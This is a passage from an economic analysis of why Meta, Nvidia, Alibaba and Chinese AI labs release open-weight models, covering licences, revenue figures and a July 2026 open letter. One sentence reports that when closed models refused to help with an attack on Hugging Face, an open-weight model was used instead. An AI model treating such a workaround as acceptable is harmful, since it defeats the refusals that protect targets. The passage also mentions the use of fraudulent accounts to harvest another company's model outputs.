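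Openness also gave Meta influence. Almost 70% of machine-learning papers that come with code use PyTorch, and Meta's managers have said they invested in it partly to control the technology's future. If everyone had settled on TensorFlow, Meta would have depended on a framework owned by Google, its main competitor in advertising. Meta also kept control of PyTorch, since only its employees could give final approval to a change.

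In September 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, with AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also on the board. According to the announcement on PyTorch's website, many companies had built teams around the framework, and it was now important to their future. Meta promised to keep investing and left the technical leadership unchanged.

Yue and Nagle speculate that by 2022 it had become clearer how companies would make money from AI, so sole control was worth less to Meta than more outside investment. *Why Companies “Democratise” Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of such donations, finds that individual developers often push for them, so corporate strategy may explain only part of the move.

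Outside companies had good reason to care who controlled PyTorch. Suppose a chip maker can spend $10 million to make PyTorch run well on its chips, and this will bring in $15 million if PyTorch keeps supporting them. If the chip maker sees a 40% chance that Meta will drop the support, it expects only $9 million and does not invest. Economists call this a hold-up problem. If a shared board cuts that chance to 10%, the chip maker expects $13.5 million and invests. A company that only builds an app with PyTorch has much less to fear, because it can keep using the framework whatever Meta decides.

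Yue and Nagle tested this by following 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023. Their regression results imply the following chances that a contributor was active in a given month.

| Contributor's employer | April 2020 to March 2022 | April to September 2022 | October 2022 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Other outside companies | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
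| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |

The middle period covers the months when Meta was privately recruiting board members. Yue and Nagle put the chip makers' increase at 47%, but their coefficients imply that the rate doubled. Chip makers did not pull ahead of other companies in the same way on TensorFlow, which makes it less likely that the rush into AI after ChatGPT caused the difference. Nvidia was an exception and contributed less after the change. Its chips were already so popular that nobody was likely to drop support for them.

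Meta's own activity fell after the announcement, and a number of its most experienced contributors left the project just before it, so total participation barely rose. Yue and Nagle conclude that shared control shifts the incentive to invest from the owner to outsiders rather than creating a new one. Their evidence comes from one change at one project, and the increase across all outside companies is not statistically significant in the final year. The evidence for a difference between chip makers and other companies is much stronger.

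### Why Zuckerberg said Meta gave Llama away

Meta launched the Llama family of language models in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared. It offered the first version only to researchers, for non-commercial use, but copies soon leaked. Llama 2 followed in July 2023 with a licence that allowed most companies to use it commercially. Meta trailed OpenAI and did not sell models. Lerner and Tirole expected a company in this position to be most tempted to release its code.

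Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave much the same explanation. On an earnings call in April 2023, he told investors that Meta, unlike some competitors, did not sell a cloud service and had no need to keep its AI software proprietary. In a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Bellan (2025), in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, later contrasted this statement with his change of course. He was claiming that L was small. A closed Llama would have earned Meta very little from outside customers, so even a small G could justify release.

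In the same letter, Zuckerberg complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he did not want Meta's products to depend similarly on another company's closed model. Meta would also have avoided this dependence by keeping Llama closed, so the argument better explains why Meta paid to develop Llama than why it gave Llama away. Releasing Llama gives Meta further protection only if free models stop OpenAI or Google from becoming a gatekeeper for the rest of the industry. Google had the same defensive motive for Android.

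Zuckerberg also expected outsiders to improve Meta's tools and standardize on them. He cited as a precedent the Open Compute Project, through which Meta published its server and data centre designs. Suppliers adopted them, which he said had saved Meta billions of dollars. On a call in February 2024 he added that open source helped Meta recruit. Both benefits belong in G.

Outside improvements could be worth a lot to a company that runs models for billions of users. Suppose Meta spends $2 billion a year on inference and outside programmers make Llama 5% cheaper to run. Meta would save $100 million a year, more than half the estimated computing cost of Llama 3.1 405B. The savings would come from better software for running models, which Meta can adopt directly even though nobody can merge thousands of fine-tuned copies into a better Llama.

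But Meta can now get many of these improvements without releasing anything, because programmers also write tools for other companies' open models. Meta opened Muse Spark in October 2026, after more than a year without a large open release. The model ran on seven existing software packages on the first day, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The benefit to recruiting also had limits. In 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a deal with the data company Scale AI that brought in its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI team.

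Llama's licence shows that Meta did not want to help the largest technology companies. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) required a company to get Meta's permission if it had more than 700 million monthly users on the day of release. Google or Apple would need permission, but a start-up that later grew past the limit would not. Users also had to display "Built with Llama", which helped Meta's reputation at no cost to it. Smaller hosting providers could sell access to Llama without paying Meta, which lost little because it was not selling access itself.

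### From a closed Muse Spark to a partly open one

Meta's releases slowed before they stopped. According to RedMonk, Meta released some early Llama models as soon as it announced them, but took 96 days to release the largest version of Llama 3.1 and did not release Behemoth, the largest model in the Llama 4 family of 2025. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025).

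Meta's new team released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and kept it closed. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as a clean break from Llama, which had a middling reception. Meta considered the model "not suitable for open sourcing", according to RedMonk, though Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models.

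| Time in 2026 | Model | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| Between April and August | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed, with Meta's first paid access for developers |
| Early August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at first, with a promise to open a version |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Weights under Apache 2.0 |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed, with no promise |
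| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, with commercial limits |
| October | Muse Wonder | Closed |

*Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Meta first charged for its models through the service it launched with Muse Spark 1.1. It describes Meta as a low-cost competitor, whereas Llama had made Meta an open alternative to OpenAI. Like a free release, selling at low prices can push down a competitor's prices, but it also brings in revenue.

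Meta gave away much less with Muse Glimmer than it had with Llama. It trained Glimmer on data generated by the larger Muse Spark models, a technique called distillation, and compressed it to run on a personal computer in under 20 gigabytes of memory, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta had already paid for Muse Spark, so Glimmer probably cost it little more. Few customers who needed the full model would switch to the small one, so releasing Glimmer under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone sell access to it, put little of Meta's income at risk.

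Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay on the same day, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). When Muse Spark 1.3 came out three weeks later, Meta would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

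Muse Spark Open kept the promise about version 1.2. It uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters at a time, and Meta gave it extra safety training because users would run it without the safeguards in Meta's own services. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, describes the terms of the new Muse Model License:

- Developers can adapt the model or include it in their own software without paying a fee.
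- A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its revenue has passed $20 million over twelve months.
- Products built on the model must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open".
- Nobody may use the model for military purposes or critical infrastructure.

The revenue limit is the same as the one in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3. Llama's licence had mainly excluded the largest technology companies, whatever they wanted to do with the model. The Muse licence instead singles out companies that sell access to the model, as MongoDB's licence did with companies that hosted its database. Meta now had its own service, which such companies could undercut because they would not have to pay for training.

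Meta did not open its best model, Muse Wonder. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that this more advanced model had launched shortly before Muse Spark Open. Wang said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives.

### Which explanation fits Meta's decisions

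Meta closed its best models in April and partly reopened an older one in October, and rising costs alone do not explain both decisions. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) cites reported capital spending on AI of $60–65 billion by Meta, far more than the cost of any Llama model. But once Meta had trained Muse Spark, it had already spent that money, whether or not it released the weights. Costs had not fallen by October either. They probably mattered indirectly, by giving Meta a reason to look for income besides advertising.

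The wish to sell access fits more of the evidence. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* says Meta could keep the new team's models proprietary and charge for them. In his August essay, Zuckerberg also planned paid versions of Meta's AI tools, with an auction to set the price of computing power, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Once Meta had customers for its models, his 2024 argument for releasing them became an argument against it, because release would now undercut Meta's revenue.

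The October timing also fits this explanation. Meta opened a version of Muse Spark 1.2 more than two months after launching it, when developers could already get version 1.3. Customers who wanted Meta's best model would still have to pay, so keeping 1.2 closed had become less profitable, and the licence protected some of the remaining profit. But Meta closed Muse Spark in April, before it had a paid service for developers, so the explanation holds only if that decision rested on expected sales.

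Safety motives are harder to separate from commercial ones, since either would lead a company to keep its strongest model closed. Meta says it tested Muse Spark Open against its framework for severe risks before release, and the extra safety training took some effort. The bans on military and infrastructure use may also reflect safety concerns. But a revenue limit doesn't make the model safer, because a host with $10 million in revenue can run it as dangerously as one with $30 million. RedMonk thinks safety reviews used to cause most delays in releasing weights, and that commercial reasons are now the more likely cause.

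Zuckerberg's account of the risks also shifted in the year before Meta returned to open weights. In July 2025 he cited safety as a reason for caution about open source. In August 2026 he told Axios that he worried more about centralization than about any specific risk that others discussed. He argued in the essay that broad access to powerful systems can help with cybersecurity, though he wanted governments to coordinate on biological risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*. If he already believed this in April 2026, general safety concerns are a weak explanation for keeping Muse Spark closed. The safety case may still have been strong for a particular model, but outsiders cannot check that without Meta's internal test results.

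Meta had a political reason to announce a return to open weights. In late July 2026 the White House floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models, and less than three weeks later, in his essay, Zuckerberg asked Washington to remove obstacles for American open models instead. That request is more convincing from a company with an open model to offer. PPC Land points out that the essay uses the phrase "open source" 16 times and never mentions advertising, which suggests that Zuckerberg was writing more for policymakers than for shareholders.

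Kitson suggests that the EU's AI Act was another motive, since it exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements. The exemption requires a truly open licence and does not cover models that pose systemic risks. Glimmer may qualify, but Muse Spark Open probably does not because of its commercial limits, so the exemption does not explain the larger release well.

Competition from Chinese models probably did more to bring Meta back to open weights. RedMonk cites a report that their share of business use on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% by the summer of 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, less than a month before Zuckerberg's essay. In Meta's own tests, K3 scored 85 on a coding benchmark and Muse Spark Open scored 76.4. Two other Chinese models also beat Muse Spark Open on that benchmark, but it beat all three at choosing and using software tools. Developers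 could therefore already download a comparable model for many tasks, which reduced what Meta could earn by keeping version 1.2 closed.

The same competition also reduced one of the benefits of openness. As in the earlier example of the server maker, making a complement free is worth much less once competition has already lowered its price. Llama had few strong open competitors in 2023, so it could do a lot to commoditize what OpenAI sold. By 2026 Chinese companies were doing this anyway, and Meta would have benefited from their cheap models without releasing its own. This may have made it easier to keep Muse Spark closed in April.

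Meta could still offer a strong open model from an American company. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, calls Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by a wide margin. He estimates that without it and Beam, a model from the start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open models would be better than the best Western one. Customers who wanted to run a model themselves but avoid Chinese suppliers had few good choices. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes Meta's return partly to businesses that want control over their models and lower inference bills.

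Sales of access therefore best explain why Meta closed its leading models and restricted hosts, and Chinese competition best explains why it reopened an older one. If sales and competition drive Meta's decisions, it should open Muse Spark 1.3 once customers have moved to a newer model and free alternatives have caught up. If it keeps 1.3 closed long after that, safety or some other concern probably matters more than its commercial behaviour so far suggests.

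## Nvidia and Alibaba: open weights that help sell chips and cloud services

Nvidia and Alibaba gain when other people run open models, because Nvidia sells chips for running them and Alibaba rents out machines and hosts models through its cloud service. Both companies are closer than Meta to IBM, which supported Linux to sell servers, middleware and services.

### Nvidia's Nemotron models

Nemotron is Nvidia's main family of open-weight language models. Nvidia also publishes some of the training data and the steps and settings used in training. Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion at a time. It scored 85.6% on PinchBench, a test of how well a model directs an AI agent. Kimi K2.5, which is about eight times larger, scored 84.8%, according to *Open-Source Speed Demon*. RedMonk counts Nemotron among the rare exceptions in a year when nearly all the largest and best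 open models were Chinese.

Publishing data and recipes would be risky for a company that lived by selling models, since it helps competitors train their own. A chip seller benefits because training requires chips. In results published in August 2026, Nvidia said that Japanese companies, start-ups and research institutions were building specialised models for their industries with Nemotron. It also announced a partnership with the Japanese government on national AI infrastructure.

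Nvidia also set up the Nemotron Coalition in March 2026 with Mistral, Perplexity, Reflection, Cursor and other AI companies, according to Rosenbush and Bousquette in *Companies Say the Risks of 'Open' Artificial Intelligence Models Are Worth It*. The members pool expertise, data and computing power, and their first joint model is meant to be the basis for later Nemotron models. IBM, HP, Intel and NEC shared a Linux laboratory while competing with each other in hardware. Nvidia's partners, however, mostly make models or applications, so a better Nemotron helps them without strengthening a competing chip maker.

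### The $26 billion figure

*Open-Source Speed Demon* reports that Nvidia plans to invest $26 billion over five years in developing open-weight models. The investor Kevin Gee repeats the figure in *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI* (2026), but it may overstate the plan. Nvidia's quarterly report for October 2025 lists the same amount, $26 billion, in multi-year commitments to buy cloud services, with payments of $4 billion to $6 billion in most years up to 2031. Nvidia expected to use these services for research and development and for DGX Cloud, its own cloud service. The passage does not mention open models.

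If the $26 billion comes from this filing, open models account for only part of it. The commitments had grown to $29 billion by August 2026, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. The full $26 billion is still a useful high estimate of the cost, because even that sum is small for Nvidia.

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, or $463 billion a year at that pace. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what it sold, was 74.8%. Spending $26 billion over five years comes to $5.2 billion a year, or 1.1% of that yearly revenue. IBM's $1 billion for Linux was 1.2% of its revenue in 2001.

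If extra chip sales earn the same gross margin, the sales needed to repay the spending are

$5.2 billion ÷ 0.748 = $7.0 billion

a year, a rise of 1.5%. The result depends on the year. Measured against the fiscal year to January 2026, when Nvidia had revenue of $215.9 billion and a margin of 71.3%, the required rise is 3.4%. Either is small enough to be plausible, and too small for anyone to detect in the accounts of a company whose revenue doubled in a year.

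However, when Nvidia is already selling every chip its suppliers can make, extra demand only lengthens the queue or raises prices. Open models are then more useful to Nvidia for attracting future customers than for increasing current sales. GfxSpeak puts Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments at $279 billion, and the company will need buyers for what it has ordered.

### Does money paid to closed laboratories reduce chip sales?

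Gee also sees a defensive motive. He argues that each dollar a closed laboratory keeps as profit from its model is a dollar not spent on chips. On this view, Nvidia funds open models to lower the price of models so that customers have more to spend on computing.

The argument leaves out the chips that closed laboratories buy to develop new models. Suppose a customer pays a laboratory $10, and the laboratory spends $2 on chips to answer the customer's questions and $4 on chips to develop its next model. A host of an open model might charge $3 for the same answers and also spend $2 on chips. Total chip spending would fall from $6 to $2, and the customer would have to buy three times as many answers to bring it back to $6. That could happen at a price 70% lower, but it is far from certain.

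Nvidia's financial commitments suggest that it does not want closed laboratories to fail. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and it has since committed up to $105 billion in credit support linked to an OpenAI campus in Ohio.

A better defensive reason for Nvidia to release open models is that it depends on a few large buyers. Four direct customers provided 61% of its revenue in the quarter to October 2025. Some of them may only assemble servers for other companies, so there may be more final users than direct customers. Even so, very large buyers can bargain harder or design their own chips. Open models let thousands of smaller companies run AI themselves, and few of these companies could bargain as hard or design chips.

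### Buying Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The price is half of the five-year figure for open models. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models. Nvidia was already the site's largest contributor, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets.

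Huang promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting competing chips and clouds, and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. Competing chip makers have reason to want more than a promise, as they did when Meta controlled PyTorch, because an owner of Hugging Face could favour its own chips without banning others. For example, it could make its own hardware the easiest choice when a user clicks to run a model. Huang has also left his job, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, is running the company for now, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). A permanent successor will decide how to interpret Huang's pledge.

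### Alibaba's Qwen and the cloud

Alibaba has released many versions of its Qwen models with open weights. Alibaba Cloud reported a billion downloads from Hugging Face by January 2026. In August, Alibaba (2026) reported more than 3 billion downloads in all and over 300,000 derivatives, which are models that others made by fine-tuning or otherwise altering Qwen. It presented this popularity as a source of cloud business, but MongoDB's experience showed that downloads are poor evidence of income.

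Customers can pay Alibaba in two main ways. They can send requests to a model on Model Studio, its hosting platform, and pay by the token, or they can rent machines and run the weights themselves. In May 2026 Alibaba said Model Studio had eight times as many customers as a year earlier. According to VectorShift's summary of the investor call, Alibaba's managers said hosting models is more profitable than renting out plain infrastructure.

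By August, Alibaba's annualized revenue from model services had passed 16 billion yuan (about $2.3 billion), according to StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. Alibaba Cloud expected it to reach 30 billion yuan by the end of the year. At the August rate, model services made up about 7% of the cloud division's revenue, which was 61 billion yuan in the September quarter. All AI products together made up 29%, based on the 17.9 billion yuan that 程 (2026) reports in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*.

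The model-service figure is the closest Alibaba's results come to a revenue figure for Qwen, but it also includes revenue from closed versions of Qwen, voice and video models, software subscriptions and other developers' models. It leaves out revenue from customers who rent ordinary machines to run Qwen weights they have downloaded. Some customers would also have used Alibaba's cloud without Qwen, so the gain from releasing the weights could be much smaller than the revenue.

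Alibaba needs a larger increase in sales than Nvidia does to recover the same cost. Suppose each spends $500 million a year on open models. Nvidia would need about $670 million in extra sales, or 0.14% of its revenue. If Alibaba keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar, as in the earlier estimate for IBM, it would need $1.25 billion, or about 3.5% of its cloud revenue. The cloud division's adjusted earnings before interest, taxes and amortisation were 14.5% of revenue in the September quarter. At that margin, Alibaba would need nearly 10% more cloud revenue, though extra sales probably have a higher margin than average because some costs are fixed.

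Cloud growth also requires heavy spending up front. Alibaba's capital spending rose by 60% in the same quarter and pushed its free cash flow further below zero, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026). Selling more of a complement pays for free models only if the complement eventually earns back the money invested in it.

### One model, two licences

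Anyone can host open weights, so a customer that Qwen attracts may pay another cloud company. Gee notes that Airbnb chose Qwen over ChatGPT for its customer service agent. If Airbnb runs the weights on another company's servers, Alibaba earns nothing from them. MongoDB had the same problem with its database. The problem is much smaller for Nvidia, because whoever hosts the model still needs chips, usually Nvidia's.

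Alibaba's treatment of Qwen 3.8-Max in 2026 fits this difference. RedMonk reports that Alibaba first kept the model closed, then released a version with 27 billion parameters under Apache 2.0. Alibaba released the largest version, with 2.4 trillion parameters, under a licence that restricts commercial use.

The smaller version's weights take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so they fit on a single H100 chip. Millions of developers could plausibly use it, and many would never have become customers for a hosted service. If the larger version's weights are as compact as Kimi K3's, they would take up about 1.3 terabytes and need at least 17 H100s. Few organisations outside the hosting business would run it. A commercial restriction on the large model therefore mainly affects companies that could compete with Model Studio, and Alibaba loses little of the goodwill it earns from the small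 one.

Delaying the release of a model's weights has a similar effect. Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, by RedMonk's count. Until then, only the developer can host the model.

### The open letter of July 2026

A dispute in Washington showed which companies want open models to remain available, whether or not they release any. Less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the US Treasury Secretary and the White House science adviser raised the possibility of sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. US officials accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, accusations that RedMonk describes as unsubstantiated.

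On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organisations published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft organised it, and it eventually had 235 signatories. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports, but Anthropic did not.

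| Organisation | Signed | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | At publication | Chips |
| Dell, IBM | At publication | Servers; software and consulting |
| Microsoft | At publication | Business software and cloud services, including access to OpenAI's models |
| Meta | At publication | Advertising |
| Perplexity, Replit | At publication | Applications built on AI models |
| Mistral, Reflection | At publication | Models, including open ones |
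| Google | That weekend | Advertising, cloud services and mostly closed models |
| OpenAI | That weekend | Mostly closed models |
| Amazon | Later or at an unreported date | Online retail and cloud services |
| Anthropic | No | Closed models |

The signatories argued publicly that open weights let organisations use advanced AI without training a model or paying the highest prices for routine tasks. They said open weights also increase competition and protect customers from depending on a single provider. They also argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as those the attackers use. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, for example, built-in restrictions stopped the closed models it turned to from helping, according to RedMonk, and it used the open-weight model GLM instead.

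The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. It calls for legal action against unlawful copying from closed models but opposes broad limits on distillation. It also asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, which would help sell chips and cloud services.

These reasons can be sincere and still suit the signatories' businesses. Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that open weights could raise chip sales by spreading the use of AI. Application developers want cheap models to build on. Michele Catasta, Replit's president, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent.

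Most of the first companies to sign the open-weights letter made their money from something other than selling access to closed frontier models, and the best-known sellers of those models signed later or not at all. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* says that none of the first signatories sold such access, but Microsoft's cloud service sells OpenAI's models, and Meta's Muse Spark was still closed. Anthropic, which did not sign, says its main worry about open weights is the danger of models without safeguards. It also had a commercial reason not to sign, so its absence doesn't show which reason mattered more.

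Signing the letter required very little of these companies. OpenAI did not have to release the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Amazon could keep hosting models that others had paid to develop. The letter is therefore good evidence that the companies benefit from open weights being available, or want to avoid rules against them, but weak evidence that they would gain by releasing their own.

Nvidia opposed restrictions on Chinese models. If it had mainly wanted people to choose Nemotron, it would have welcomed a ban on Nemotron's strongest Chinese competitors. Its opposition makes sense if it earns money whichever model people run. It may also have wanted to avoid worse relations with China. Its quarterly revenue from customers based there had fallen from $8.1 billion to $3.0 billion in the year to October 2025.

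### When other companies' models are just as useful

Nvidia also benefits from other developers' open models, which raises doubts about paying for its own. If open models as a whole raise Nvidia's sales by 10%, Nemotron must account for 15% of that increase to repay $5.2 billion a year. That share can include only sales Nvidia would not have made if customers had just Qwen, Kimi and other open models. As in the bundle-pricing example, there is less to gain from adding a free product when competing products already exist.

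Alibaba faces the same question because it also hosts other developers' models. According to StatementDog, its managers said in August 2026 that these models brought in sizeable revenue at margins similar to Qwen's. If so, Alibaba could earn money when a customer uses DeepSeek, a model it did not pay to develop. RedMonk notes that Amazon and Microsoft have developed models less aggressively than Alibaba and Google, though all four run large clouds. To justify its cost through cloud sales, Qwen must therefore attract customers who would otherwise have used another cloud. The published figures do not show how many such customers it attracts.

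Nvidia also has reason to fund its own Nemotron models because it cannot count on other developers' free ones. The US government could still ban Chinese models, and Chinese developers could design theirs for other hardware. DeepSeek has begun running its models on Huawei's chips, according to Gee, and Alibaba has its own chips in mass production. A model that runs best on a competitor's chip does little for Nvidia's sales. Nemotron protects Nvidia against both possibilities. IBM had a similar reason to want an operating system that Microsoft and Sun did not control. If other developers keep releasing strong models that run well on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia could cut its own spending on models and lose little.

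## DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu: open weights without a large second business

Several of the best open models that help Nvidia sell chips come from three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai). None of them has a second business on the scale of Nvidia's chips, Alibaba's cloud or Meta's advertising to pay for its models. They mostly sell access to their own models, and free weights let other companies sell access to the same models.

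DeepSeek and Zhipu have kept the MIT licence for recent models, while Moonshot and a fourth company, MiniMax, now limit commercial hosting, according to 李.

| Company | Recent open model | Licence | Main source of funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 | MIT | A hedge fund, then outside investors |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | MIT | Shareholders, through a Hong Kong listing |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Its own, with a revenue limit for hosts | Venture capital |
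| MiniMax | M3 | Its own, with a similar limit | Shareholders, through a Hong Kong listing |

### Who pays for the models

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, paid for DeepSeek's early models, so the company could give them away without answering to outside investors. By July 2026 DeepSeek was reportedly considering new funding weeks after raising $7 billion. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, adds that DeepSeek has begun preparing to go public. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, will for the first time have to balance investors' expectations against the cost of computing.

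Moonshot has relied on venture capital since Yang Zhilin co-founded it in 2023. Its investors include Alibaba and Tencent. In May 2026 it raised more than $2 billion from the delivery company Meituan, the state-owned operator China Mobile and others, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Its annual recurring revenue, a projection of yearly sales from current subscriptions and usage, rose from $200 million in April to $300 million in June. The revenue figures come from unnamed people quoted in *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), not from audited accounts.

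Zhipu must publish its accounts because its shares trade in Hong Kong. The table combines figures from Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, which uses the company's former English name, and Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| Million yuan | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
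|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 312 | 724 | 191 | 954 |
| Gross profit | 176 | 297 | 95 | 252 |
| Research and development | 2,195 | 3,180 | 1,595 | 2,131 |
| Loss | 2,958 | 4,718 | 2,358 | 2,072 |

In the first half of 2026, Zhipu took in about $142 million and spent $317 million on research and development. Its loss was slightly smaller than its research spending, so its revenue roughly covered all its other costs.

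Zhipu has to keep paying for new models because they become outdated so quickly. It released six versions of GLM in about 11 months. Some were relatively cheap improvements. For instance, GLM-5.3 has the same design and size as GLM-5.2 and differs only in having a month of further training.

Zhipu's gross profit was 26.4% of revenue in the first half of 2026. At that margin, covering the research bill would take half-yearly revenue of

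2,131 ÷ 0.264 = 8,072 million yuan,

which is about 8.5 times what Zhipu earned. If the margin rose to 50%, as it was a year earlier, 4.5 times would be enough.

Zhipu's gross margin fell because its main business shifted from installing models on customers' own machines to selling access through its online platform. In 2025, installations brought in 74% of revenue at a gross margin of 49%. Installation and support complement free weights, much like the services IBM sold with Linux. By the first half of 2026, the platform brought in 86.5% of revenue, mainly from customers who pay by usage. The platform's gross margin was only 19% in 2025. Zhipu says it scaled back installations deliberately. Free weights may also have made it harder to charge for a licence to run the same models.

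Investors are covering the difference because they expect far higher profits later. China Money Network put Zhipu's market value at $66 billion in September 2026, more than 230 times its annualized half-year revenue. Moonshot's valuation of about $50 billion was 167 times its reported recurring revenue. At these valuations, a company can fund several years of research by selling a small stake, but only while investors remain optimistic.

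### What they gain by releasing weights

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found these later models cheap and effective. But the later models were also better, so they might have attracted attention even if Moonshot had kept them closed.

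Attention from users also helps attract investors. Lerner and Tirole argued that open-source programmers can use their public record to raise venture capital, and a little-known laboratory can do the same with a released model. *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Moonshot's value rose from $31.5 billion in a round completed in the summer to about $50 billion by October. Selling $3 billion of new shares would take 6% of the company at the higher value, compared with 9.5% at the lower one. K3's strong test results probably account for much of the increase, and investors could have seen those results even if Moonshot had not released the weights.

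Liang Wenfeng said in a 2024 interview that openness earns a company respect and helps it attract talented people, and that a closed model gives only a temporary lead. If the lead is temporary, DeepSeek loses little by giving it up. The argument is weaker for a company that has just raised billions of dollars and needs to earn them back, since even four months of exclusive sales could be valuable to it.

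Many foreign customers will not send confidential data to a Chinese company, which gives Chinese companies a further reason to release their weights that American ones mostly lack. Taboga points to Chinese laws that require companies to cooperate with state intelligence, wherever their servers are. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted similar restrictions that July. A foreign bank that would never buy access from DeepSeek can still run DeepSeek's weights on its own machines. L, the profit from staying closed, is therefore close to zero for such customers. Running the weights locally does not remove every risk, because training could have introduced hidden faults or biases.

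Under an MIT licence, though, customers who trust the weights can use them without paying the developer. The developer earns income from trust abroad only if some of these users later buy its own service, or if the companies that host the model have to pay it.

### Costs that the accounts may leave out

Chinese central and local governments support AI developers through investment funds, public computing centres and vouchers that make computing power, data and model services cheaper. Taboga warns against attributing any particular model's low price to subsidies, because efficient engineering and commercial strategy can also lower prices and nobody can yet separate the three effects.

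The size of the subsidy also depends on its form. When a state fund buys shares on the same terms as private investors, it gives the company little that it could not have got elsewhere. This may be true of China Mobile's investment in Moonshot, which had plenty of private backers. Discounted computing is closer to a gift, and harder to detect. Zhipu's capital spending was only 75 million yuan in 2025, which suggests that it rents most of its chips, so a computing subsidy could appear in its accounts as a smaller rental bill.

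State support helps to pay F, the cost of development, but does not by itself give a company a reason to release the weights. RedMonk argues that China sees open-weight models as a means to become the leading AI power by 2030. A government with that aim might favour companies that publish weights, though neither Zhipu's accounts nor the reports on Moonshot's funding mention publication as a condition of support. The state can also make business harder. Moonshot had to move its legal home from abroad to China before it could apply to list its shares, and Kitson reports that Chinese agencies have opened data security investigations involving Moonshot and DeepSeek.

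A dispute over copying makes the costs even harder to compare. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. In July a White House official said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that Moonshot denies K3's performance came from distillation, and Taboga notes that the claims remain contested. If the claims are true, Anthropic paid for part of the work, and the Chinese companies' spending understates what it would cost to build such models independently.

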